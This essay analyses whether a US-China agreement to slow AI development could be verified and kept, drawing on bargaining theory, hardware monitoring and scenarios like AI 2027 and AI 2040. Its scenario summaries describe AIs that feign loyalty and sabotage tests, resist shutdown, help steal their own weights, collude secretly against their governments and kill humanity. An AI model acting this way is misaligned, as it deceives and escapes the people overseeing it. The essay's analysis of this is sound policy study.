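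In the model, each state decides in every period whether to pay for research. Research may bring a discovery, which is useful in itself and may be the breakthrough that wins the race. It may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them never changes. If either state breaks the bargain, both are free to race from then on.

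Whether the bargain works depends on how far behind the laggard is. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, which Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If ordinary discoveries are valuable, the laggard will always do research unless it gets something in return for stopping, and the leader will offer that only if it feels threatened. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share, so the bargain holds only when the gap is exactly two. They call this the "Goldilocks" effect.

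Higher stakes can help here, the opposite of the payoff model's result. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to share anything. A large prize gives the leader a reason to share, but it also gives the laggard a reason to cheat.

Paying the laggard in cash works less reliably than sharing technology. If the leader pays cash, it keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then it can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it falls too far behind. The leader, expecting that, sees no point in paying, so the two may never reach a deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. For some parameter values in the model, the deal holds even if the leader cannot detect secret research, because the laggard gains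 more from free technology than from paying for research that gives it only a small chance of winning.

The equivalent for AI would be for the United States to share its older models and methods while China gave up its attempt to build superintelligence. US chip controls do the opposite. The model also ends when one side wins, and it assigns the loser a fixed amount of harm. But a Chinese government would want to know what the United States would do after winning, and whether any promise about that could be binding.

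### Promises that a stronger state need not keep

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly and there should therefore always be some settlement that both sides prefer. States may miss that settlement because each hides its true strength and has reason to bluff. This is a serious problem with AI, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it. States may also face a commitment problem, where they can see the settlement but fail to reach it because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later.

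Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace. The threat of punishment at the next meeting, which often makes cooperation possible in repeated dealings, does not help here because the one who keeps his word may be dead. A successful AI breakout would be similar, since by definition the victims of a decisive strategic advantage cannot recover and retaliate.

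An advantage to moving first can leave no agreement that both sides would keep. Suppose two equal states each have a 65 per cent chance of winning a war they start and a 35 per cent chance of winning one the other starts. If each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is in dispute by fighting, neither will keep the peace for less than 55 per cent of it, and the two shares add up to 110 per cent. Fearon doubts that military advantages have often been this large, and notes that even in 1914 leaders did not reason this way. AI could be an exception if a breakout of a few months were decisive.

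He is even more doubtful about trust dilemmas. It seems "farfetched" to him that two states would fail to solve one if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk. That supports Katzke and Futerman's optimism if they have described the situation correctly. But if Washington and Beijing talk for years without reaching a deal, at least one of them would probably rather cheat.

Shifting power can also create a commitment problem, even when nobody is cheating. A rising state can offer a declining one generous terms today, but it will want better terms for itself once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore fight now, while it still can. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

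Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that one condition covers many such cases. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in a single period is larger than what the states would save by not fighting. In a simple version with patient states, the declining state fights if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make the declining state fight. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 100 percentage points.

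So the theory suggests that a nuclear power would look for ways to act before it was too late, such as sabotage or a crash programme of its own. It does not predict all-out war over AI, which would destroy far more than half of what is at stake. Fearon and Powell also show that better information would not remove the motive to act early. In their models, declining states act because they know exactly how strong their rivals are.

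Powell's condition also gives a reason to expect an AI slowdown to be more stable than it looks. Slowing the technology also slows shifts in power, and slow shifts leave room for compromise. The danger returns if the limits end suddenly, especially if one side has accumulated more computers.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It gives a country that builds superintelligence alone a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold that country to its earlier promises. Other countries might welcome superintelligence and a share of the wealth if they could be sure of their independence. One proposed remedy is an AI that would refuse to help its own government subjugate other nations. That would address the commitment problem directly, but only if foreigners could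 check that the AI would refuse and that nobody could retrain it.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states make few arms treaties because the inspections needed to detect secret cheating can also give the other side a military advantage. For example, a visit to check a base for banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. States can reach a deal only if some level of access reveals enough to assure the other side of compliance without revealing enough to give it such an advantage.

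Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, they write, because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use what it learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit the building of large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, because verifying those limits would have required inspections. This is one more reason for AI agreements to limit large data centres rather than research methods. Checking methods means reading a company's code and notes, which could teach inspectors how to build better AI. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report reflect the same concern within a single country.

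Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They draw on the argument in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not woven into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. But they argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, and that states could keep military AI in separate buildings. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to manage with much less compute. A superintelligence project is also harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial work when companies use the same chips to serve customers, train models and run automated research.

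In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would be possible if monitoring gave away no secrets, however tempting it was to cheat and even if the response to cheating was slow. With perfect monitoring, a side that cheats gets only what it would have got by arming openly without an agreement, because its rival sees the violation at once and responds just as fast as it would have anyway. A deal weakens neither side and saves both the cost of an arms race, so both prefer it.

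This result and the timing condition seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. In their basic model, only one state can arm, and the other offers it concessions not to, whereas an AI pause would restrain both sides. If one side had broken up its research teams or put its computers in storage to comply, it would respond more slowly to a breakout than if it had never signed. Perfect monitoring therefore makes a deal safe only if each side can still restart quickly.

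### Near-real-time verification

A device that confirmed compliance and disclosed nothing else could satisfy both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one way to build it. Each AI chip would carry a second processor, in a tamper-resistant case, that could prove claims about how the chip had been used without disclosing the details. For example, it could show almost continuously that nobody had used the chip in a training run above an agreed size.

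Governments would have to trust the device, and each would worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the chip shutting down if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of new devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, testing one in every thousand devices would give a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of the sabotaged ones. With 5,000 sabotaged devices, the chance would be above 99 per cent.

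They also give a condition for a stable deal. Let U be the value of winning a race compared with keeping the deal, q the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. Losing counts as zero, the same as catastrophe. Neither side cheats if

U × (1 − q) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the deal and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the deal is stable as long as w is below 74 per cent. A cheat whose rival notices at once and resumes its own work has little head start, so w stays near 50 per cent. Catastrophe alone deters cheating when q is above 1 − 1/U, which is one third in this example. (The study gives this limit as 1/U, but that does not follow from its own formula.)

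Fast detection helps only if governments do not value victory too highly. If winning is worth more than about 2.2 times the deal, the limit on w falls below 50 per cent, and a government would prefer an even race with no head start to the agreement, even if cheating were detected instantly. Aarne and Petrie note that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U anywhere from 2 to 10. They consider 1.5 reasonable because states care more about keeping what they have. They also admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe makes cheating look less attractive than it is, since most governments would rather lose to other humans than to an AI.

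Near-real-time verification shortens only the detection stage of a response. If a response takes nine months, including four for detection, instant detection would cut it to five. But a rival that only wants to resume its own AI work needs no allies and can start immediately. Aarne and Petrie say that a breakout would then have to become decisive "perhaps in a matter of hours", which they do not find plausible. No measured speed-up in AI research comes close to compressing months into hours.

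They therefore prefer chips that report violations to chips that block them. If chips enforced the rules and one state secretly learned to unlock its own, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, whereas chips that only report would leave every state free to respond. But every state would then have large numbers of unrestricted computers, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be extremely fast. In the formula, that danger raises q and makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes any mistake or false alarm more damaging.

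The system can only monitor chips that are part of it. A state could stockpile unmonitored chips, or claim that some monitored ones had gone missing in transit. A covert project that used these chips would not set off an alarm, so rivals would have to find it by slower means.

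## AI 2027, other scenarios and wargames that include a deal

The formal models compare a government's choices at a single moment. Scenario writers must also decide who proposes a deal, who is ahead at the time, and what both sides do in the months before inspectors arrive. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is the best-known story of an AI race between the United States and China. Both of its endings include a treaty, but each treaty comes after superintelligence exists, so neither would help a government that wanted to prevent a breakout.

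### How the lead changes

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August the gap is two months. But AI now does most of the research. It makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 10 times faster in June and 25 times faster in August, so the last two months of work are equal to 20 to 50 months at the human pace. American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

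The early part of this path has proved fairly accurate. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI doubles the company's pace of algorithmic progress around the end of 2026. METR's rough estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was similar, though it was for a slightly different quantity. In the scenario, a lead of months becomes frightening only when research runs ten or more times faster, and nobody has measured a speedup that large.

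The two endings diverge in October 2027, after evidence leaks that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain soon replaces Agent-4 with a weaker system whose reasoning people can read.

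| Date | China's position | What happens to the idea of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Two months behind | Chinese approaches to American diplomats fail |
| November 2027 (race) | Three months behind | China offers large concessions for a pause, and the US refuses |
| 2029 (race) | Heavily armed, like the US | The two sides' AIs propose a treaty, and both governments accept |
| December 2027 (slowdown) | Level, but with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute | Diplomats discuss several options and choose none |
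| February 2028 (slowdown) | Slightly behind | The US president considers a deal and decides to try to win |
| July 2028 (slowdown) | Behind | The two sides' AIs negotiate a treaty, and both governments accept |

The December failure is the most instructive. Although the slowdown has cost OpenBrain its lead, the Americans can expect to regain it without a deal, because the president has moved other American companies' computers to OpenBrain and, with AI doing all the research, the side with more computers will pull ahead. China sees this too and considers going to war if it can't get a slowdown. Engineers in both countries have been working on ways to verify an agreement, but neither government is convinced that these methods would catch cheating, and neither wants to be seen giving in.

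By February the American lead is growing again. OpenBrain's AI sets out three options for the president: hold back, race or compromise. He chooses to race, thinking that if war breaks out he can probably still make a deal before it turns nuclear. His choice illustrates the commitment problem, in which the side that expects to gain will not accept limits on itself.

### Consensus-1

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has a superintelligence called Safer-4 by April 2028. Its developers disagree about whether it is aligned, and some beg for more time, but it turns out to be aligned. DeepCent's system, DeepCent-2, only pretends to be loyal. The Americans suspect this and raise it at a summit in June, but the Chinese government's tests, which DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged, find nothing wrong.

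A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain. DeepCent-2 does not care about China or its people and wants resources in space for its own projects. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Neither trusts the other, so in *AI 2027* they design a third AI together, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce the bargain. No later order or retraining can override that priority. Over several months, both countries then replace their AI chips in step, under international monitoring, with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

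The two governments sign a public peace treaty, which the story calls a "decoy". Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole conversation, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public terms. So the American government signs knowing about a second agreement that the Chinese government has not seen.

Once replacement is under way, cheating is supposed to be too dangerous. If a country breaks the deal when 30 per cent of the chips on each side are new, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own computers that enforce the treaty, as well as all of its rival's. Each side may well have secret data centres, but once Consensus-1 runs on most of a country's computers, it will search that country for hidden sites and expose them.

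### Whether the deal is stable

This works well between equals but less well when one side is much stronger. Using compute as a rough measure of strength, the United States has 5 units and China has 1 in the scenario's December 2027. With 30 per cent of the chips replaced, an American government that broke the deal would have 3.5 units on its side and 2.5 against it (1.5 from its own replaced chips and China's 1). It would be the weaker side only once replacement passed 40 per cent. *AI 2027* has both sides replace their most important chips first, so that point would come sooner. Until then, the deal adds little to what restrained Washington before it signed, chiefly the risk of nuclear war.

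In AI 2027, once most of the chips are new, the deal is about as stable as any treaty could be, because a government would have to win a civil war before breaking it. Having a machine enforce the deal solves the commitment problem only for those who know what the machine will do. The public treaty is supposed to give China practically everything it wants, but China's government has no way to check that it will. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the Communist Party's attempts to suppress protests, and a drone-assisted coup removes the Party from power. The superintelligences on both sides have planned this for years.

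The race ending illustrates the same point more starkly. Both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 combines their goals. Neither country cheats, the arms race ends, and diseases are cured, but Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030.

An appendix to *AI 2027* accepts that nobody could build such an enforcer today. It argues that building one will be easy once people can align a superintelligence, because an AI that reliably follows its developer's rules could follow a treaty instead. That is plausible, but the enforcer would be useless for a slowdown meant to gain time to solve alignment, because governments would have to solve alignment before they could build it.

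### Inspections and a way out

Neither ending has inspections early enough to prevent a breakout, although *AI 2027* describes how they might work. The simplest option is for both countries to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. Each side would assume that the other had hidden a few clusters. *AI 2027* suggests that these might be acceptable for a while, since a cluster with 5 per cent of the former compute would do research only about 5 per cent as fast.

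In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress 200 times faster than humans alone would by February 2028. A hidden project running at 5 per cent of that speed would still be ten times as fast as human researchers, while everyone who obeyed the treaty made no progress. In a year it could achieve up to ten years of ordinary progress, though ideas would become harder to find.

The scenario's other main option is to leave the chips running and fit them with devices that report what the chips are doing. Small secret sites then matter less, because the large monitored sites can keep doing research and stay ahead of them. But this helps only if the treaty allows a good deal of research, because a given number of hidden chips gives a larger advantage when legal research is more tightly restricted.

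The treaty also offers no way out. It has no notice period or procedure for changing its terms, and Consensus-1 would ignore an order to stop. This prevents a breakout by withdrawal, but it also means nobody can correct a mistake in the design. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not recommend any of this. They wrote the slowdown ending as one way humans might stay in control after the events of 2027, and said their policy advice would be quite different. That advice became Plan A, which includes both inspections and a way to withdraw.

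### Rivals one month behind

*AI 2027* has a single dominant American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a variation called *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* In it, two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain, and China is more than six months behind until it steals OpenBrain's models. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. It helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, allies with DeepCent's AI, and later offers itself to dozens of governments that fear American domination.

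With rivals so close, no American company will slow down alone. The companies also release powerful models early to attract customers and investors. This leads to a fatal accident in a hospital, which alarms the public and helps prepare the government to act when the evidence against Agent-4 leaks. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the president then forces OpenBrain to sell the merged company most of its computers. A government can end a race between companies in this way because it has authority over all of them. It has to end the race if it wants to sign a treaty, because a deal that restrained only the leading company would put another American company in front within a month.

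No such authority exists above the United States and China. In December 2027 Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at a nuclear response if the Americans continue. The AIs again reach a settlement. DeepCent's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elaris's aligned system, Elara-3, gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

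This result is surprising because the American side is stronger. A few weeks earlier, the two misaligned AIs had put their own chance of taking over at about 10 per cent, yet they get 75 per cent of the prize. They get this much because they mind a war much less than their opponents do. Two sides with nearly equal power therefore won't necessarily reach an equal bargain. In talks between humans, a government that cared less about casualties, or had less to lose, could use the same advantage.

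Unlike the treaties in *AI 2027*, this one starts before anyone has superintelligence. The new chips will take nearly a year to make, so for the first few months inspectors enforce the treaty by crude means. The parties shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so they can't train new models. Intelligence agencies hope that undeclared compute is below 5 per cent of the total. But if it were 4 per cent, the hidden chips would equal two-fifths of the compute still running legally, and only they could train a new AI.

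In the story, the treaty could collapse at any time during these months. AI Futures Project explains in a note that both outcomes seemed plausible, and that the main author chose the one in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model. The scenario is therefore no evidence that such a deal would survive. It does show that the parties would first have to get through rationed AI services, an economy in disarray, and mass surveillance to look for hidden data centres and biological weapons.

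The author also tried to write endings without Consensus-1, or with a version that served many nations, and ran into problems with each. He leaves open whether this reflects something real or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo commented that he thinks the scenario moves a little too fast and is a little too optimistic, and that the Americans might simply have kept racing and won.

### Limited deals and slow erosion

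The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, imagines deals that humans negotiate. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells CFG's five scenarios in full, and one of them centres on an agreement between the US and China. In late 2027, a commercial AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer and the US military stop it. The sum is small, but the incident frightens governments into cooperating. In early 2029, a leading American company says it can no longer make its newest model safe to release and asks both governments to ban anything more capable.

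The two governments don't agree to stop AI development, because each fears that the other would continue at a secret site. Instead, they agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models and to ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Both governments can check compliance because releases are public. The agreement allows secret development, so neither government would have to cheat to pursue it. But this also means the agreement does nothing to prevent a breakout, as both governments know.

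In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems and find a reliable method of alignment. The United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a stronger treaty in 2031, under which the IAEA inspects licensed companies and the members can vote each year to raise the limit on capability. Humans have a normal way to change this treaty's terms, which Consensus-1 lacks, but both agreements come only after the hardest technical problem is solved. The only attempted theft is of a licensed company's model, by a country outside the treaty.

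In the other ending, alignment research lags and the original agreement weakens. Negotiators discuss fitting chips with tamper-resistant devices that would make a full pause verifiable, but they can't rule out that someone would remove the devices or make chips without them. American officials start to think further advances could be decisive in a war over Taiwan within two years. In July 2031 the head of the leading company urges the new president to reconsider the limits. Weeks later the president announces a twelve-month "controlled pilot" of powerful research AIs in government data centres. Beijing announces its own within days. Both governments publicly call the pilots confidence-building measures, but generals on each side treat them as a race.

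In this staged withdrawal, neither side has cheated in secret or formally left the agreement. Each step has a respectable explanation, and inspectors could report only what the governments had already announced. This seems at least as realistic as a hidden project, and it requires only a growing suspicion that a decisive lead might be possible.

In another CFG scenario, the United States and China never reach a deal. Both set up secret military AI projects, and a proposed pause fails because neither can verify what the other is doing. China quickly discovers the American project, although only about 200 people are supposed to know about it. The scenario does not describe how China finds out, so it provides little evidence about how long a real project could stay hidden.

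### Exercises with human players

In a scenario, one group of writers decides what every government does. In a wargame or tabletop exercise, different people play the parts, and they may surprise the organisers and one another. Facilitators describe the situation, the players choose their moves, and the facilitators decide what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. Kokotajlo has since said that sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens "quite often" in the ones his group runs, which is why he takes the three-company scenario seriously. But "quite often" could mean a fifth of games or half, and *AI 2027* doesn't report how many exercises reached a treaty or whether anyone then broke it. The exercises and the scenarios also share organisers and many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

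Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies, has a longer published record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. This is the most relevant finding from any of the exercises because it suggests that players can reach deals but then have trouble keeping them. However, it rests on facilitators' observations, and the paper's abstract does not distinguish secret cheating from open withdrawal or give the frequency of either.

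RAND, an American research organisation, has run "Day After AGI" exercises on the arrival of human-level AI, in which players act as senior American officials in a crisis. This format helps researchers learn what a president's advisers would argue about and what information they would lack. It can't test whether a treaty would hold, because the players are all on the same side and have no treaty partner to deceive.

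Games with opposing teams are good at revealing possibilities. A player may find a loophole that the designers missed, or mistake a defensive move for an attack. Players also have to act on their beliefs about each other, which no single author can fully imitate. If experienced officials repeatedly failed to agree on what counted as a violation, that would be useful to treaty drafters, even if it happened in only three games.

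How often players cheat is much harder to learn. If 25 independent games had produced no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 11 per cent (at that rate, 25 games in a row without cheating would happen about one time in twenty). Games with the same facilitators and rules are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. To reliably detect an increase in cheating from 20 per cent of games with a short lead to 40 per cent with a long one, organisers would need about 80 games of each kind.

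A deeper problem, which running more games would not fix, is that the organisers invent the payoffs. They have to decide how much a decisive lead is worth, how likely a secret project is to succeed and how soon rivals find it. In the formal models, these quantities determine whether cheating is worthwhile. If a facilitator lets one secret project in three go undetected, players who notice will cheat more than they would if the figure were one in twenty, so the result will partly reflect the facilitator's guess.

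Players also face different stakes from governments. A player can start a covert project by passing a note to the facilitator, whereas a government would have to recruit hundreds of people, divert chips and keep the secret for years. A player who is caught suffers some embarrassment. Most exercises also end within a day or two, so players have little reason to protect a reputation, which could make them cheat more than governments would. But they know that nobody will die if they trust the wrong rival, which could make them sign treaties too easily.

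## The secret project in AI 2040: Plan A

The agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A* begins before anyone has superintelligence and has to last about ten years, so both governments have plenty of time to break it. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario on 9 July 2026, included a branch in which China tries. The group also estimated how much compute a government could hide and how likely a hidden project would be to win, and concluded from these estimates that cheating would not be worthwhile.

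### The terms of the deal

In the scenario, without a deal, AI would take over programming in early 2030 and superintelligence would arrive about a year later. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the first year relies on crude measures that are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare what they have bought and sold, starting with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training runs stop, but companies can keep running their existing models. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute, and most other countries have joined.

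The two governments also take joint control of the chip supply. As Astral Codex Ten explains, only a few companies design or make AI chips, and all of them are in countries that Washington or Beijing can pressure. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and they place inspectors in the factories. They also move existing chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors and monitoring devices can track what the chips are doing. The devices would take a year or two to develop. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that the first hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

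Research restarts in 2030 under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. Companies must publish nearly all their AI research, but they keep the trained models secure. Regulators steer them towards using more computers instead of inventing better algorithms, because a government can guard or switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published idea. In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the limit stops rising. Researchers spend the next five years using these systems to work out how to align more powerful ones, and careful progress towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

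### Why China would join, and whether Washington would

In the scenario, Chinese leaders already fear unemployment, social unrest and AI that escapes human control. They also fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

China would get more than a nominal tie, because once companies publish their methods, Chinese firms can catch up with American ones without stealing anything or repeating the research. Under Plan A the leader shares almost everything and also slows down, which goes well beyond the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled, where the leader passes its older discoveries to the laggard and keeps its lead. The United States does keep an advantage in hardware. Hamamoto reports that the parties divide compute and robots, with 35 per cent going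 to the United States, 20 per cent to China and 45 per cent to the rest of the world.

American officials may object to the features that attract China. One reader of the scenario argued that China would never accept being frozen a year behind and would demand the right to catch up first, by which point the United States would have "burned our entire lead". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that two other commentators expect China to refuse any deal that makes American superiority permanent, and that one of them expects America to insist on such a deal. If both predictions are right, no terms exist that both countries would sign. Mowshowitz agrees that finding such terms would be difficult at best, but replies that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them attractive.

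AI 2040's alternative scenarios give the sceptics some support. In Plan C, as in Plan A, China insists on checking compliance for itself, but the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres and the talks fail. Washington agrees to the same demand in Plan A because the exercise assumes a wise American government. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges this assumption and says that only America's rivals were required to behave believably. The scenario is therefore some help in judging how Beijing might answer such an offer, but it can't show that a president would make one. Five of the scenario's authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3 and 15 per cent.

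Kokotajlo argues to Americans that their lead is worth less than it looks. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but that he thinks its AIs more likely than not would under current conditions. A president could also use superintelligence against domestic opponents, which is hard to do with nuclear weapons. An American official who believes this would see little loss in sharing the lead, while one who thinks companies can control their AIs would see sharing it as giving up the country's main advantage over China. Treasury Secretary Bessent has praised that advantage, which suggests that the present administration is closer to the second view.

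Kokotajlo now favours a different order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. Washington would not have to wait for a treaty, but it would have to restrain its own companies before it had any inspectors in China.

### The project under the dam

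In the covert-project branch, China signs the agreement and secretly builds an AI centre under a hydroelectric dam. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's compute had been going into AI research, so the project has 0.5 per cent of that amount.

The secret project progresses very slowly. One reader calculated that the branch implied AI at the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why the project should need more than ten years to do what would otherwise have taken one. An author answered that compute drives progress and this project has very little of it. A rough calculation supports this answer. If progress were proportional to compute, a year's work for 100 million H100-equivalents would take 500,000 of them 200 years. The fourteen-year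 timeline therefore already allows for a great deal of outside help.

Most of the help the secret project gets comes from the agreement itself. Its researchers can read virtually every new algorithm the legal companies discover, because the agreement requires the companies to publish them. They don't get the finished models, large parts of the training data or the computers, so they know how others trained a better AI but have to repeat the work on a small fraction of the machines.

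They also have to keep those machines running. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a project lasting until 2044 would have to replace nearly all its chips at least twice, while inspectors watched the factories that make them. It could make the chips last longer by running them less, but that would slow the project further.

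The secret project does not catch up with the legal ones in time. Companies worldwide have had AI at the level of top experts since 2035, eight years before the project would get there. By 2040, in the main scenario, lie detectors and new ways of monitoring computers without exposing private data have convinced both governments that no covert project remains, and the legal developers start working towards superintelligence. Lie detectors reliable enough for this don't exist yet, so the deal's later years depend on someone inventing them. "AI 2040: Plan A" gives the secret project in the branch less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win.

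The margin is only three or four years. A project that started in 2030 and needed 30 per cent less time than this one would have superintelligence in 2040. The timetable also assumes that the deal begins about a year before AI automates programming. One author warns that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts later, because AI could already be doing much of the research. Yet Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins.

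### What each estimate measures

Several small percentages appear in discussions of Plan A, and people easily mistake one for another.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 1% | The most compute each government thinks the other could be hiding after the first year |
| About 1.5% | Existing chips that the two governments fail to locate |
| 0.5% (median) | World compute that a competent Chinese project could divert |
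| 0.25% | World compute that the project under the dam has |
| Under 10% | The chance that the project under the dam stays hidden and wins |
| About 20% | One author's estimate of the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on track to |

The 1.5 per cent comes from Astral Codex Ten, which reports the authors' view that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A missing chip may be in a secret government laboratory, but it may also have worn out or been sold by a smuggler who kept no record of the buyer. Astral Codex Ten reports that even in the worst case, where China has hidden all 1.5 per cent, China would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

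The 0.5 per cent is a median estimate for a single competent effort that begins a year before the deal and gives the United States no unambiguous evidence of a violation. AI 2040: Plan A gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent. The median is twice the share that the branch gives to the project under the dam, and the upper end is more than five times that share. In an early version of the analysis, the median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as under the dam. The branch therefore tests the agreement against a project smaller than the median estimate. A project of median size might still fail, but the figure of under 10 per cent is for the smaller one.

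The 20 per cent is harder to reconcile with the rest. The author who gives it also says that neither government may be likely to attempt a significant covert project. If the chance that either does is 50 per cent, an overall risk of 20 per cent would mean that a project, once started, had a 40 per cent chance of overtaking the deal or threatening to. The estimate differs from the branch partly because it defines success more broadly. The 20 per cent covers projects of every size, including American ones, and includes cases in which the other side discovers a project late and has to abandon the limits to stay ahead. The project under the dam counts as a success only if it stays hidden and wins. Even so, a Chinese official who read both estimates would have little reason to think that cheating was hopeless.

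The authors have studied American cheating less than Chinese cheating. The same author guesses that an American project could divert about as much compute as a Chinese one. But the United States starts with the best models and many of the best researchers, so it might make more progress with the same number of hidden chips. Chinese leaders would want the American case worked out in as much detail as the dam before signing.

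### Open research and what leaks

Because publishing research also helps a hidden project, "AI 2040: Plan A" considers two more secretive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site, and auditors from both countries approve redacted reports for the outside world. The researchers still go home from time to time, taking what they have learned with them. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay inside for long periods and can send out almost nothing.

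One author estimated what would leak under each. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, whose results exist only in the finished models' weights. The share of total progress that a covert project could use is therefore the average of the two leaks. With open research, that is the average of 67 and 10 per cent, or about 38 per cent.

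| Regime | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress usable by covert projects | Safety-relevant information available to the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

These are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The last column shows why they still prefer open research. Moving from filtered to total transparency gives a covert project another 14 per cent of progress, but it more than doubles the safety information that outside scientists can see. AI 2040: Plan A treats regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake as a greater concern than a secret project, and it favours having as many people as possible check the regulators' reasoning. Openness also makes cheating harder inside the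 licensed data centres, because a company disguising a forbidden training run there would have to fool everyone who reads the public records as well as a small team of auditors.

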